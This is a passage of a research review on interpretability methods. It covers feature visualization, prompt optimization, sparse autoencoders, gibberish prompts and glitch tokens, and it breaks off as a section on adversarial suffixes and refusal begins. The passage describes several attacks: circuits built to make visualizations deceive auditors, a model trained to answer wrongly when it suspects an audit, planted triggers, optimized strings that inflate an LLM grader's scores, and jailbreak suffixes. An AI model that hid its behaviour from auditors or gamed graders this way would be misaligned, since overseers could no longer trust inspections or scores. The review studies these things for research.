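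People did well with synthetic pictures, but with photographs they did better and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Experts did no better than lay participants. Units that Olah and colleagues had picked as especially interpretable gave only slightly better results than random ones, and the difference was not significant.

This task favours natural images, however. If the reference photographs show dogs and one of the two new photographs shows a dog, a participant can answer correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to eyes, fur or whole animals. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues therefore used an intervention in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in one of two places. One position reduced the activation as much as possible and the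 other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the version that activated the unit more.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (2020) | Choosing between two covered versions (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Near chance | 60% |
| Synthetic | 82% | 67% |
| Natural | 92% | 66–67% |

Guessing gives 50% in both tasks. Natural images lost their advantage in the second task, but synthetic images did not gain one, even though they were meant to answer this kind of question. Always choosing the version in which the main object was visible gave 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The fixed square may partly explain them, because it often covers more or less than the part that matters.

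*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the first task to nine models and collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units. Natural images were more helpful than synthetic ones in every model for which the researchers had both. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they knew of no method they could justify. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary ResNet-50, but much less helpful than natural images. Newer and larger models were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With natural images, people were right about 80% of the time when the two test images were extreme cases, and accuracy fell sharply when the cases were less extreme.

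### A circuit that makes a feather detector look like a donut detector

These studies measure how useful the pictures are for ordinary networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) asked whether a picture can be entirely wrong about how a unit responds to photographs. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's picture without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data.

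Their "fooling circuit" uses six units in Inception-V1. Unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts, and both are part of the original network. Unit E is a small added classifier that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualization, including the unfinished images from earlier steps. The other three units combine these outputs:

B = max(0, D − k·E)

C = max(0, F + k·E − k)

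A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F. For a photograph, E is 1, so B receives a large negative number and outputs 0, while the two k terms in C cancel. Unit A therefore equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, which turns C off and makes A equal to D. With k = 100, the activations might be:

| Unit | Photograph of a feather | Optimized image of a donut |
|---|---|---|
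| D, donuts | 2 | 25 |
| F, feathers | 30 | 1 |
| E, photograph or not | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 25 |
| C | 30 | 0 |
| A | 30 | 25 |

Visualizing A starts from noise, where E is 0. The gradient therefore comes only from D, and E stays at 0 as the image develops, so the result is an image of a donut. On photographs, A responds to feathers but not to donuts.

Geirhos and colleagues built the same circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each unit's picture was replaced with another unit's. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E distinguished the two kinds of image 99.49% of the time. By replacing D with a new filter, they could also make a unit's picture resemble the *Mona Lisa*. The altered network matched the original's answers on 98.6% of images from a dataset that contains no ImageNet classes, so the manipulation does not depend on photographs of familiar classes.

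A second method needs no classifier, because optimized images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. In a ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues left each unit's original output y unchanged and added the output of another unit:

y_new = y + max(0, v(x) − b)

Here v(x) is the response of an added filter, and b is a threshold at least as high as its response to any photograph in the training set. If the highest such response is 10, a threshold of 10 makes the added unit output zero for every training photograph. An optimized image that raises v to 40 adds 30 to the output. The added filter includes the original filter, so increasing y eventually activates the added filter too. It also has a much stronger component unrelated to the original, which then dominates the optimized image. All 512 units of one layer ended up with almost the same visualization, and ImageNet accuracy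 did not change.

Adversarial training makes this harder but does not prevent it. In a robust ResNet-50, some photographs activated units slightly more than the optimized images did. The researchers had to lower the threshold so that the added units responded to about 1% of test images, and accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%.

Both methods require access to the weights and an intention to deceive. They matter most to an outside auditor who relies on the pictures to inspect a company's model. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that each trick is easy to detect once someone knows about it. An auditor could also visualize units D and F, whose pictures remain correct, or stop the optimizer before it crosses the silent unit's threshold. Geirhos and colleagues expect a new trick to follow each new defence, as happened with adversarial attacks.

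### Whether ordinary networks process photographs and optimized images alike

The fooling circuit works by sending photographs and optimized images through different units. To see whether something similar happens without tampering, Geirhos and colleagues examined an unmodified Inception-V1. They chose ten classes at random and made ten pictures for the output unit of each. Then they recorded all the activations in each layer and measured how similarly two images ranked them. For each layer they reported

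(S_opt − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

S_opt is the average similarity between an optimized image and photographs of its class, S_same is the average between two photographs of the same class, and S_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. An optimized picture of a cat would score 1 if it activated a layer as photographs of cats do, and 0 if it were no more similar to them than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas are.

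The score stayed around 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone did not explain the low scores. In most layers, two photographs of the same class from a different dataset were much more alike than an optimized image and a photograph, even when the network had never seen any of that dataset's classes.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because their measure compares every activation in a layer, and most of those may have little effect on the output unit being studied. A photo of a cat and an optimized image could activate the same few decisive units while differing in thousands of others. Researchers could test directly whether both images activate the output through the same units by switching off the units that matter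 for photos of cats and checking whether the optimized image still activates the output.

A high score would not be enough either. In an example from the paper, all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check but wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows.

### What a maximum can determine about a function

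Geirhos and colleagues prove that no method based only on a unit's extremes can be reliable for every network, though better priors might produce more natural pictures. They treat a unit as a function f from images to numbers between 0 and 1. An observer receives an image with the lowest activation, an image with the highest, and the two values, and has to predict f(x) for every other image x.

Always guessing halfway between a unit's lowest and highest values gives an error of at most half the range. The theorem shows that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule and any unit, one can construct another unit with the same extremes on which the rule does no better than that.

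| What the observer knows about f | Largest error, as a share of the range |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that a neural network computes it | At least 1/2 |
| It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | At least 1/2 |
| It is made of linear pieces | At least 1/2 |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | At least 1/4 |
| It is linear in two or more inputs | At least 1/2 in some cases |
| It is linear in one input, or constant | 0 |

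A slightly altered version of their example for two inputs shows how even linear functions can mislead. Take

f₁ = 0.99·x₁ + 0.01·(1 − x₂)

f₂ = 0.01·x₁ + 0.99·(1 − x₂)

with both inputs between 0 and 1. Each function has its maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and its minimum of 0 at (0, 1), so their visualizations are identical. At (1, 1), however, f₁ is 0.99 and f₂ is 0.01. The maximum shows that a high x₁ and a low x₂ work together, but not which of them matters.

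Knowing the largest slope f can have helps only if that slope is less than twice the average slope between the two extreme images. Otherwise, the observer cannot even tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Under the theorem's assumptions, which allow any training data, knowing that the network was trained does not help.

These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't show that training on photographs produces such misleading units. Geirhos and colleagues leave that question open. The theorem also measures error at the single worst image, which might be one that no camera would produce. The researchers point out that the argument extends to a unit's most activating natural examples, so it doesn't favour photographs over optimized images.

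The human studies are the best defense of feature visualization. If units in ordinary networks commonly behaved like the fooling circuit, people who had seen only synthetic pictures could not have chosen the right photograph 82% of the time. As Geirhos and colleagues point out, nobody can know beforehand which units have trustworthy pictures, but an investigator can check afterwards, as Olah and colleagues did when they turned from a picture of a dog's head to photographs with similar textures. The picture then only has to suggest a good hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the method for exploration, together with other methods, but not for confirming an explanation.

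### Trading activation against fluency in text

A language model's input consists of tokens, so the optimizer cannot adjust it smoothly, and the equivalent of image noise is an unreadable string. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which searches for text that activates a unit and is also plausible as text. It maximizes

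L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · H(t)

Here f(t) is the unit's activation on prompt t, and H(t) is the average cross-entropy per token, which is high when a language model finds each next token surprising. The weight λ determines how much activation the search gives up for fluency. Since no single value suits every unit, the algorithm keeps eight prompts, each with its own λ:

1. For each prompt, it uses the gradient to find the 512 most promising replacements at each token position.
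2. It makes 32 copies of each prompt and replaces one token in each copy with one of those candidates.
3. From all the copies, it keeps the best prompt for each value of λ.
4. It repeats this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one prompt to escape dead ends.

The resulting prompts range from readable to strongly activating. Thompson and colleagues searched for prompts that would make the model Pythia-12B write "dog" next. One moderately fluent result ended with animals that "can quickly startle your". A more strongly activating one began with "canine not running" and continued with stray punctuation and code symbols. They barred the search from using the word "dog" because otherwise it often just repeated the target.

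Their most detailed case is a neuron in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B. It responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and even more strongly to combinations such as "i.e. for example". These combinations suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases, but a search through ordinary text would probably miss them because people rarely write them.

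A single search for inputs that activate this neuron can also be misleading. Almost every prompt that produced an activation above 5 involved an example-related phrase, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. Across 60 searches from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. An investigator who ran only the least successful search would have seen no activations above 5, where the neuron has a clear meaning, and the most successful search alone might have missed the unrelated triggers.

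### Testing the method on 205 features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so later work applies the search to features from sparse autoencoders. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) selected 205 such features from Gemma and Llama language models. They chose features that varied in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. They also looked for interesting features, so the set is not a random sample.

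The experiment compared EPO with two new versions of it. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist shows GPT-4o the current prompts and adds GPT-4o's suggestions to the search. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with some random others, and has a second language model rewrite the rest. The comparison also included GCG, a search that ignores fluency; GPT-4o alone, given a description of the feature and its strongest known examples; and those examples themselves, which came from ordinary text.

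The table gives the percentage of features for which the method in each row reached a higher activation than the one in each column, counting only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9.

| Method | EPO | EPO-Inpainting | GCG | GPT-4o | Known examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | – | 37.0% | 92.4% | 97.3% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 42.0% | 93.7% | 98.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | – | 92.4% | 98.6% | 96.9% |
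| GCG | 6.3% | 7.6% | – | 82.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 1.4% | 17.9% | – | 17.3% |

All three versions of EPO beat the known examples for about 95% of features. GCG does badly here mainly because most of its results fall outside the fluency limits. Those limits are generous, however. The "canine not running" prompt with stray code symbols would fall within them, even though its cross-entropy under Pythia-12B is 8.8, compared with an average of 3.7 for ordinary 12-token passages. The limits are based on a different model's cross-entropy, but text within them is clearly not always text that people would write.

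Text that activates a feature more strongly does not necessarily explain it better, but it can correct an explanation based on ordinary examples, as it did for two features. The automatically written description of one feature misled GPT-4o, but optimized prompts showed that the feature responds mostly to the number "1". Known examples suggested that the other feature responds to recent celebrities, but the search got stronger responses with famous people from the past.

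A search that optimizes an output has more ways to succeed without revealing the intended pattern. In one of the benchmark's story tasks, the target word was "rash", meant as a judgement on a politician's health plan. EPO instead produced a sentence mentioning shingles and fever, which made "rash" likely in its medical sense. EPO also rarely recovered planted triggers, finding a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never a longer one.

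The choice of optimization target made a large difference. Graham and colleagues studied a model trained to give wrong answers when a prompt suggests an audit, and found a direction in its activations that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Optimizing inputs towards that direction instead of towards wrong answers elicited the behaviour in nearly 100% of cases. But they needed examples of the trigger to find the direction, so this method could not have discovered an unknown trigger.

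### When a replacement network can stand in for the model

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network, so an input that strongly activates one of its features may reveal something about the autoencoder and not the language model. This is a particular risk for optimized inputs, because the autoencoder learned to reconstruct activations from ordinary text. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, September 2026) analyses this problem for sparse autoencoders and transcoders, two types of what Ladner and Althoff call "interpretable replacement networks". A transcoder takes the input to one of the model's MLP blocks, which process each token separately, and approximates the block's output.

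They first measured whether the 20 most active features remain the same when the wording changes. Their score is the number of features in both top-20 lists divided by the number in at least one. A score of 0.54 means that about 14 of the 20 features are the same, and 0.13 means four or five. The table shows some of the averages over all layers.

| Replacement network | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full paraphrase |
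|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 1.5B, autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These numbers alone do not show that the replacement is unfaithful. The model itself may process the two wordings differently, in which case a faithful replacement should too. GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21% of the single-synonym swaps.

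Ladner and Althoff therefore define faithfulness by comparing the replacement directly with what it replaces. A transcoder is δ-equivalent to an MLP block on a set of inputs if

max over h in the set of ‖MLP(h) − transcoder(h)‖∞ ≤ δ

so no coordinate of the two outputs ever differs by more than δ. For an autoencoder, the comparison is between the activations and their reconstruction. The set is a box that gives every activation a permitted range around its original value. It contains infinitely many points, so testing examples can reveal a large error but never rule one out. Their algorithm instead calculates a range that must contain every possible difference between the two outputs.

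They prove that if the algorithm accepts a value of δ, the bound holds everywhere in the box. The proof assumes that an existing verification method is correct, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the steps they added. The method can also certify individual features. If a feature's activation never falls below 4 in the box, and fewer than 20 other features can ever reach 4, that feature must stay among the top 20.

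For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 1, the verified error was below 1, about as large as the changes that perturbed inputs caused in the model's own activations. The verified error was larger in later layers, but attacks also found larger errors there, so the increase is not just a result of cautious calculation. Training the layer-6 autoencoder to reduce the verified bound lowered it by about 90%, but the method could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. More may survive in practice, because the guarantee covers every point in the box, including activations that no text produces.

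The paper's opening example shows that the feature list can change within a small region of activation space, but not that swapping one word is enough to cause the change it describes. In the example, replacing a word with a synonym supposedly turns features about culturing a pathogen into features about workplace culture, so that a safety auditor would approve a dangerous request. According to the appendix, the researchers formed a region from the activations of reworded sentences, then searched inside it for a point that suppressed four biology-related features. They don't report a sentence that produces that point.

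A certified replacement can stand in for its layer on a perturbed input if that input's activations lie inside the verified box and δ is small compared with the differences that affect the model's behavior. Neither condition guarantees that the features are labeled correctly, or that the replacement has a feature for everything the layer represents. Each certificate covers only one layer. Ladner and Althoff built each box from activations observed at that layer and cannot yet combine the boxes into a guarantee for a whole language model.

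### From a strong activation to a claim about the unit

An optimized input proves that a unit can reach a certain activation, and for text it also provides a prompt that produces that activation. This can refute some explanations. If a unit supposedly responds only to correctly spelled English, a response to "exmaple" shows that the explanation is wrong. But optimized inputs cannot show that an explanation covers everything the unit responds to, even if many searches find similar inputs.

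Describing the normal role of the "example" neuron in Pythia-12B would require ordinary text sampled across its whole range of activations, not just the highest ones. If most of its activity lies below 5, "detects examples" describes only a small part of what it does. However, natural data cannot separate patterns that always occur together, as Olah and colleagues pointed out.

Changing the input can separate them. Thompson and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time and measured how far each replacement lowered a neuron's activation, much as Zimmermann and colleagues had covered parts of photographs. Such tests show what activates a unit in a given context, but not whether the model uses the unit. To test that, an investigator has to change the activation itself on ordinary inputs, for instance by setting it to zero, and measure how the model's output changes. For a sparse autoencoder feature,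 the investigator has to change the language model's own activations, because changing only the autoencoder would not affect the model's output.

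## Unreadable prompts that language models respond to

Some prompts work well on a language model even though they are nonsense to a person. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) tested how well OPT-1.3b, a small language model, could name the continent a place belongs to. An obvious prompt is the name of the place followed by "belongs to the continent of", but the model gave more right answers when the name was followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough", a string that a search algorithm had found.

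If the argument Ilyas and colleagues made about images also holds for text, unreadable prompts contain patterns that models have learned from real language and that people overlook. This is in one way easier to check for text than for images, because a prompt consists of separate tokens that a researcher can read, delete or swap one at a time.

### How a search ends in gibberish

Like EPO, these searches swap one token at a time and use the gradient to choose candidates. Each token enters the model as a list of numbers, its embedding. Replacing a token whose embedding is e_old with one whose embedding is e_new changes the loss L by roughly

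(e_new − e_old) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient at that position. The slope can change a lot between two embeddings, so GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses this estimate only to shortlist tokens, typically 256 for each position. It then computes the true loss for 256 single-token swaps, keeps the best and repeats.

Nothing in this procedure rewards readable text. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, there are roughly 10⁵¹ strings of ten tokens, and hardly any of them are sentences. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that this is where the gibberish comes from. The usual search for a prompt q that produces an answer a minimizes −log P(a|q). Much as EPO penalizes surprising text, they add a term for how improbable the prompt itself is:

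−log P(a|q) − log P(q)

They then start from a readable guess and make random edits, accepting or rejecting each one according to these probabilities. In tests on 371 factual questions, most of the resulting prompts were readable, and the model was only slightly less confident in the answer than when given the real question.

The missing term is only part of the explanation. GCG with the same term still produced gibberish when it started from random tokens, but much more fluent text when it started from a readable question, so the search also gets stuck near bad starting points. The readable prompts had failures too, such as "was the and fought in ww1 together too?", which got the answer "France" instead of the name of an alliance. The experiment used a model with only 1 billion parameters, and unrestricted GCG still produced the most confident answers. Even so, the experiment suggests that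 much of the strangeness comes from the search, as it does in feature visualization.

Prompts found by search, such as the continent prompt, averaged 46% accuracy on OPT-1.3b across 24 kinds of factual question, compared with 29% for human-written ones. But the search used up to 1,000 examples with answers for each kind of question, and nobody had tuned the human-written prompts on them. When Kervadec and colleagues ran the same search on untrained copies of the model, accuracy was 0% in nearly every case. The prompts therefore draw on what the model learned in training and don't simply supply the answers.

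### Garbled sentences that models can translate back

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, applied the argument of Ilyas and colleagues to text directly. For an ordinary sentence S, they looked for a garbled string x that maximizes

Σ over models M and tasks t of log P_M(S | x, t)

where t is an instruction such as translating the string into natural language. A string scores well if two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Vicuna, can both turn it back into S. The search starts with the words of S in random order, with exclamation marks scattered among them.

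The team then asked plain-English questions about the garbled sentences. One set contained 100 short statements about invented companies and people, so that no model could answer from memory. The other contained 100 easy arithmetic problems. The "other models" below are five that the team had not used in the search, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B.

| Questions and models | Natural text | Shuffled words and noise | Garbled text |
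|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Arithmetic, the two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Arithmetic, other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The search starts from shuffled words with noise, so they are the right baseline. Optimization recovered about 59% of the accuracy that the other models lost to shuffling and noise on invented facts, and 44% on arithmetic. This substantial gain can't come from quirks of Mistral or Vicuna alone.

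Many of the original words survive in the garbled prompts, so it is less clear what the search adds. In one example, the original statement is that a company called EcoGardens had launched a new packaging initiative. The garbled version still contains "EcoGardens", "launched" and "initiative", as well as "nouvelles", which is French for "new". Duan and colleagues scored these answers by looking for keywords, so a model asked which company launched the initiative could be marked correct for copying the only name in the string.

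The arithmetic problems are a better test because solving them requires matching each number to what it describes. To check whether keywords alone were enough, the team kept only the 30%, 50% or 70% of tokens that most influenced the model, with or without random tokens in between. Llama 3 70B solved at most 28% of these versions, compared with 75% of the garbled ones. But this control can delete facts needed to solve the problem. In the published example, a question about starfish arms loses the number 14 even when 70% of the tokens remain, while the garbled version keeps every number. A fairer control would keep all the original words in order and add only noise, to show whether the optimized tokens do more than partly restore the word order.

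Results were much worse when the researchers removed the original words from both the starting string and the list of candidates. They acknowledge that their strings are therefore not completely unnatural.

In the fixed-label experiment on images, only the perturbations indicated the right class, whereas in these prompts the surviving words and the optimized tokens indicate the same answer. A closer counterpart to the image experiment would keep the words of one sentence and optimize the remaining tokens until models respond as they would to a different sentence.

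### Training on garbled instructions

Duan and colleagues also trained models on garbled text. They took 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, had GPT-4 shorten the instructions, and garbled the shortened versions without changing the answers. They compared models trained on this set with models trained on the shortened natural instructions. A GPT-4o judge preferred the answers of the garbled-instruction models 49.7% of the time on average, so the two kinds of training seemed about equally good.

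A win rate near 50% would be impressive only if the instructions made a large difference. A model can learn the style and format of a good answer from the answers alone, so the result should be compared with that of a model trained with empty or random instructions. The table gives accuracy on MixEval, a collection of questions from established tests.

| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
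|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
| Garbled | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

The two smaller models were about 2 to 4 points less accurate or more accurate after training with empty instructions than with natural ones. On the multiple-choice questions alone, Llama 3 8B did best after training with empty instructions (57.9%), ahead of garbled (55.2%) and natural ones (54.5%). The 70B model is more informative because natural instructions improved its overall accuracy by 12.9 points over empty ones. Garbled instructions gave 11.7 of those points, so the garbled text must have conveyed most of what the instructions contributed.

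But surviving words could have conveyed it, and the comparison did not include instructions made of shuffled words and noise. Without that baseline, the result shows that models can learn from badly damaged instructions, but not that they learn from patterns people can't read.

Another experiment gives some evidence that the garbled strings have their own regularities. After training on garbled mathematics problems, four models solved 31.8% of new garbled problems on average, compared with 20.6% after training on natural versions. The models may have learned to read unfamiliar patterns, or just to ignore the kind of clutter that this search leaves in the prompts.

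### Which tokens do the work

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for garbled prompts that have the same effect as a given natural one. They had a model write 100 responses to an ordinary prompt p*, then looked for another prompt p that made those responses as likely as possible. The distance between the two prompts is

average over responses d of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

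and it is zero if both prompts make every response equally likely. For "Name two ways to aerate soil", the search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", at a distance of 3.7. GPT-4 tried to guess the original prompt from the responses and suggested "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", at a distance of 19.4.

The garbled twin is closer to the original than GPT-4's fluent English question is, but part of the twin is readable. "Két" is Hungarian for "two", so the twin specifies two ways to aerate soil, a detail that GPT-4's question omits. The comparison also favours the search, which minimized this distance.

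Twins found on Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, often worked on other models from 2023 and 2024. A GPT-4 judge gave the top mark to 75 of 100 responses from Gemini Pro and 62 from GPT-4, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. The search for these twins started from GPT-4's readable guesses, so leftover readable words may explain much of the transfer.

Melamed and colleagues replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word. This generally changed the model's behaviour more for the twins than for natural prompts, so the twins' odd-looking tokens seem to contribute to their effect, along with the few readable words.

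Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used GCG to find 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same short continuation as a natural text. They could delete at least one token from 73% of these prompts without changing the continuation, and they removed 2.6 tokens on average. They could almost never remove the last token, which usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation, whereas most neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occur together in the model's training data.

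They then replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers, and hundreds of unrelated tokens worked just as well in their place. Others were keywords that only a few tokens could replace, often related ones, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". In one prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. The prompts were more than lists of keywords, because shuffling the tokens before the last one nearly always stopped the model from producing the original continuation.

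The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Melamed and colleagues measured changes in the probabilities of 100 whole responses, which can detect a small shift, while Rakotonirina and colleagues looked at one continuation of about eight tokens. The unknown-word marker may also be disruptive itself. Most ordinary substitutes in the 2024 study had a strong effect too, and a token counted as a filler if enough of the 10,000 substitutes worked. How much can be deleted also depends on the model. For the one instruction-tuned model in the 2024 study, a token could be deleted from only 27% of prompts.

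People can partly explain these prompts once they know what the prompts do. The four researchers, who could see the continuation, marked the tokens they thought mattered. The marked tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, and the rest had a median of 15. Nobody tried to predict a continuation from the prompt alone, which would be a much harder test of whether the prompts are readable.

Natural prompts behaved in much the same way. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. Gibberish prompts may therefore work largely because of how these models process any text. A search for a prompt that produces one exact continuation has to find a suitable last token and a few cues to the topic, but the other tokens don't have to form a sentence.

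### Whether gibberish takes a separate route through the model

Kervadec and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models process unnatural prompts along a distinct internal pathway. They compared human-written prompts, prompts found by search, and optimized sequences of embeddings that match no real token. For each prompt, they recorded which units in the model's MLP blocks were active. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was 33 to 66 between prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 between prompts of different kinds.

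They also looked for units that were typical of one kind of prompt and strongly influenced the output. Those typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, while many of those typical of machine-generated prompts responded to code, punctuation or unusual characters. For searched prompts, however, this comparison used only four units in each of two small models, and in the larger model these units also responded to many ordinary words.

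Low overlap doesn't establish a separate mechanism, because a prompt full of code fragments will activate units that respond to code whether or not those units help produce the answer. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, tested this by intervention, using prompts optimized on 17 open models and one small model trained on children's stories. A simple classifier could tell optimized prompts from natural ones using only a few activations. Zeroing the activations that best separated the two kinds disrupted natural prompts about as much as optimized ones in most layers.

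So these activations indicate that a prompt is unnatural, but the model doesn't rely on them more for unnatural prompts than for natural ones. The test could miss a pathway spread thinly over many units, because the intervention removed only the most distinctive activations in one layer at a time. Still, the result is evidence against the strong version of the 2023 claim, that gibberish works through mechanisms that ordinary language does not use.

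### Tokens that models had rarely seen

Models also respond at length to strings that contain no message. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) gives examples of responses to short strings of characters from several writing systems. The models often wrote that the string was unreadable and that they should ask for clarification, but carried on anyway, sometimes inventing a task. These examples show that a long response to gibberish isn't evidence that the string has a hidden meaning. They were chosen to illustrate extreme behaviour, so they don't show how common it is.

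Some strange responses come from the tokens themselves. Melamed and colleagues found in 2025 that optimized prompts rely on tokens that are rare in the training data, and suggested that a search may favour these tokens because the model has not learned to handle them well. Researchers working on prompt search had discovered extreme cases, now called glitch tokens, in 2023.

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, were developing a search for prompts that make a language model produce a chosen text. To understand the space they were searching, they clustered the embeddings of GPT tokens and looked up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) confirm in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* that they found these tokens by studying the embeddings,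 not from an optimized prompt.

When Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat each of its 50,257 tokens, and tested ChatGPT on the few thousand that GPT-3 failed to repeat. This left 374 problem tokens, of which they classed 133 as truly weird. Many looked like user names or fragments of online shops and game logs. They suggested that such strings had been common in the text used to build the list of tokens, but rare or absent in the more carefully selected text used to train the models.

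Land and Bartolo (2024) confirmed this explanation in *Fishing for Magikarp* without optimizing any prompts. If a token never appears in the training data, training barely changes its input embedding, except that a penalty on large weights may shrink it towards zero. An unusually small embedding should therefore indicate that a token was rarely or never seen in training. In OLMo, a model with public training data, this measure and similar ones closely tracked how often each token occurred in training. As a separate check, they wrote repetitive prompts that normally make a model very likely to produce a given token. They counted a candidate as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

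GPT-NeoX and OLMo use essentially the same token list, but only GPT-NeoX was trained on the text used to build that list. Land and Bartolo confirmed just 10 under-trained tokens among 993 candidates in GPT-NeoX, while OLMo had 178. The problem therefore comes from a mismatch between the text used to build the token list and the text used to train the model. It continued in later models. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, pointed to a token that the DeepSeek models of that time could mistake for an emoji or a mathematical expression.

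Glitch tokens are a clear case of a flaw that several models share. The same strings caused trouble in both ChatGPT and GPT-3 because the models share a token list and learned almost nothing about these strings. A transfer test might wrongly suggest that the strings contain a real pattern in language.

### A word that raised essay grades

Optimized text led directly to a discovery in *Fooling LLM graders into giving better grades through neural activity guided adversarial prompting* (Yamamura and Ganguli, 2024), which studied Llama 3.1 8B as a grader of school essays. A linear readout of the activations halfway through the model predicted its eventual grade with a correlation of 0.8 to 0.9, even at the end of the essay, before the model had written anything.

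The researchers averaged the readout directions for the top grade over two essay topics and two sets of grading instructions. They then optimized short strings that, when added after an essay, would push the activations along this average direction. Because they targeted an internal direction instead of a particular output, the strings could work with various answer formats. After the researchers removed tokens that contributed little, the three best strings all contained the same everyday word near the beginning, one unrelated to essay quality.

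A repeated word could be an accident of the search, so Yamamura and Ganguli deleted each token in turn and measured the grades again, this time with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Deleting the repeated word sharply reduced the gain, while deleting many other tokens made little difference.

They suspected that the cause was the chat format that developers train models on, which uses this word to label what a person has written to the model. Inside an essay, the word could make the text after it look like a message from the person who had asked for the grading. The rest of each string was mostly readable and favourable to the essay. When the researchers replaced the positive words with their opposites, grades fell, as this explanation predicts.

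To test the cause, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B twice on about two million conversations. The runs were identical except that one replaced the word in the chat format with a special token that appears nowhere else. The optimized strings raised grades far less in the model trained with the new token. This is much stronger evidence than the strings alone, because changing the suspected cause largely removed the effect.

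Attacks on image classifiers rarely lead to an explanation this specific. It helped that the important part of the string was a single readable token, which the researchers could delete from the input and replace in the training format. The strings were less effective on larger models, and they sometimes lowered the grades of weak essays. The retraining test used only strings optimized against the original model, so a new search against the retrained model might find a different weakness.

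## What adversarial suffixes show about refusal

An adversarial suffix is an optimized string, usually unreadable, that makes a chat model answer a harmful request instead of refusing it. Like the study of essay grading, research on refusal started from a direction in the model's activations, in this case one that controls refusal. Researchers found this direction without optimizing any input, then used it to study what suffixes do.

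### A direction found with ordinary requests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared chat models' activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, all in plain language. For a given layer and token, they subtracted one average from the other:

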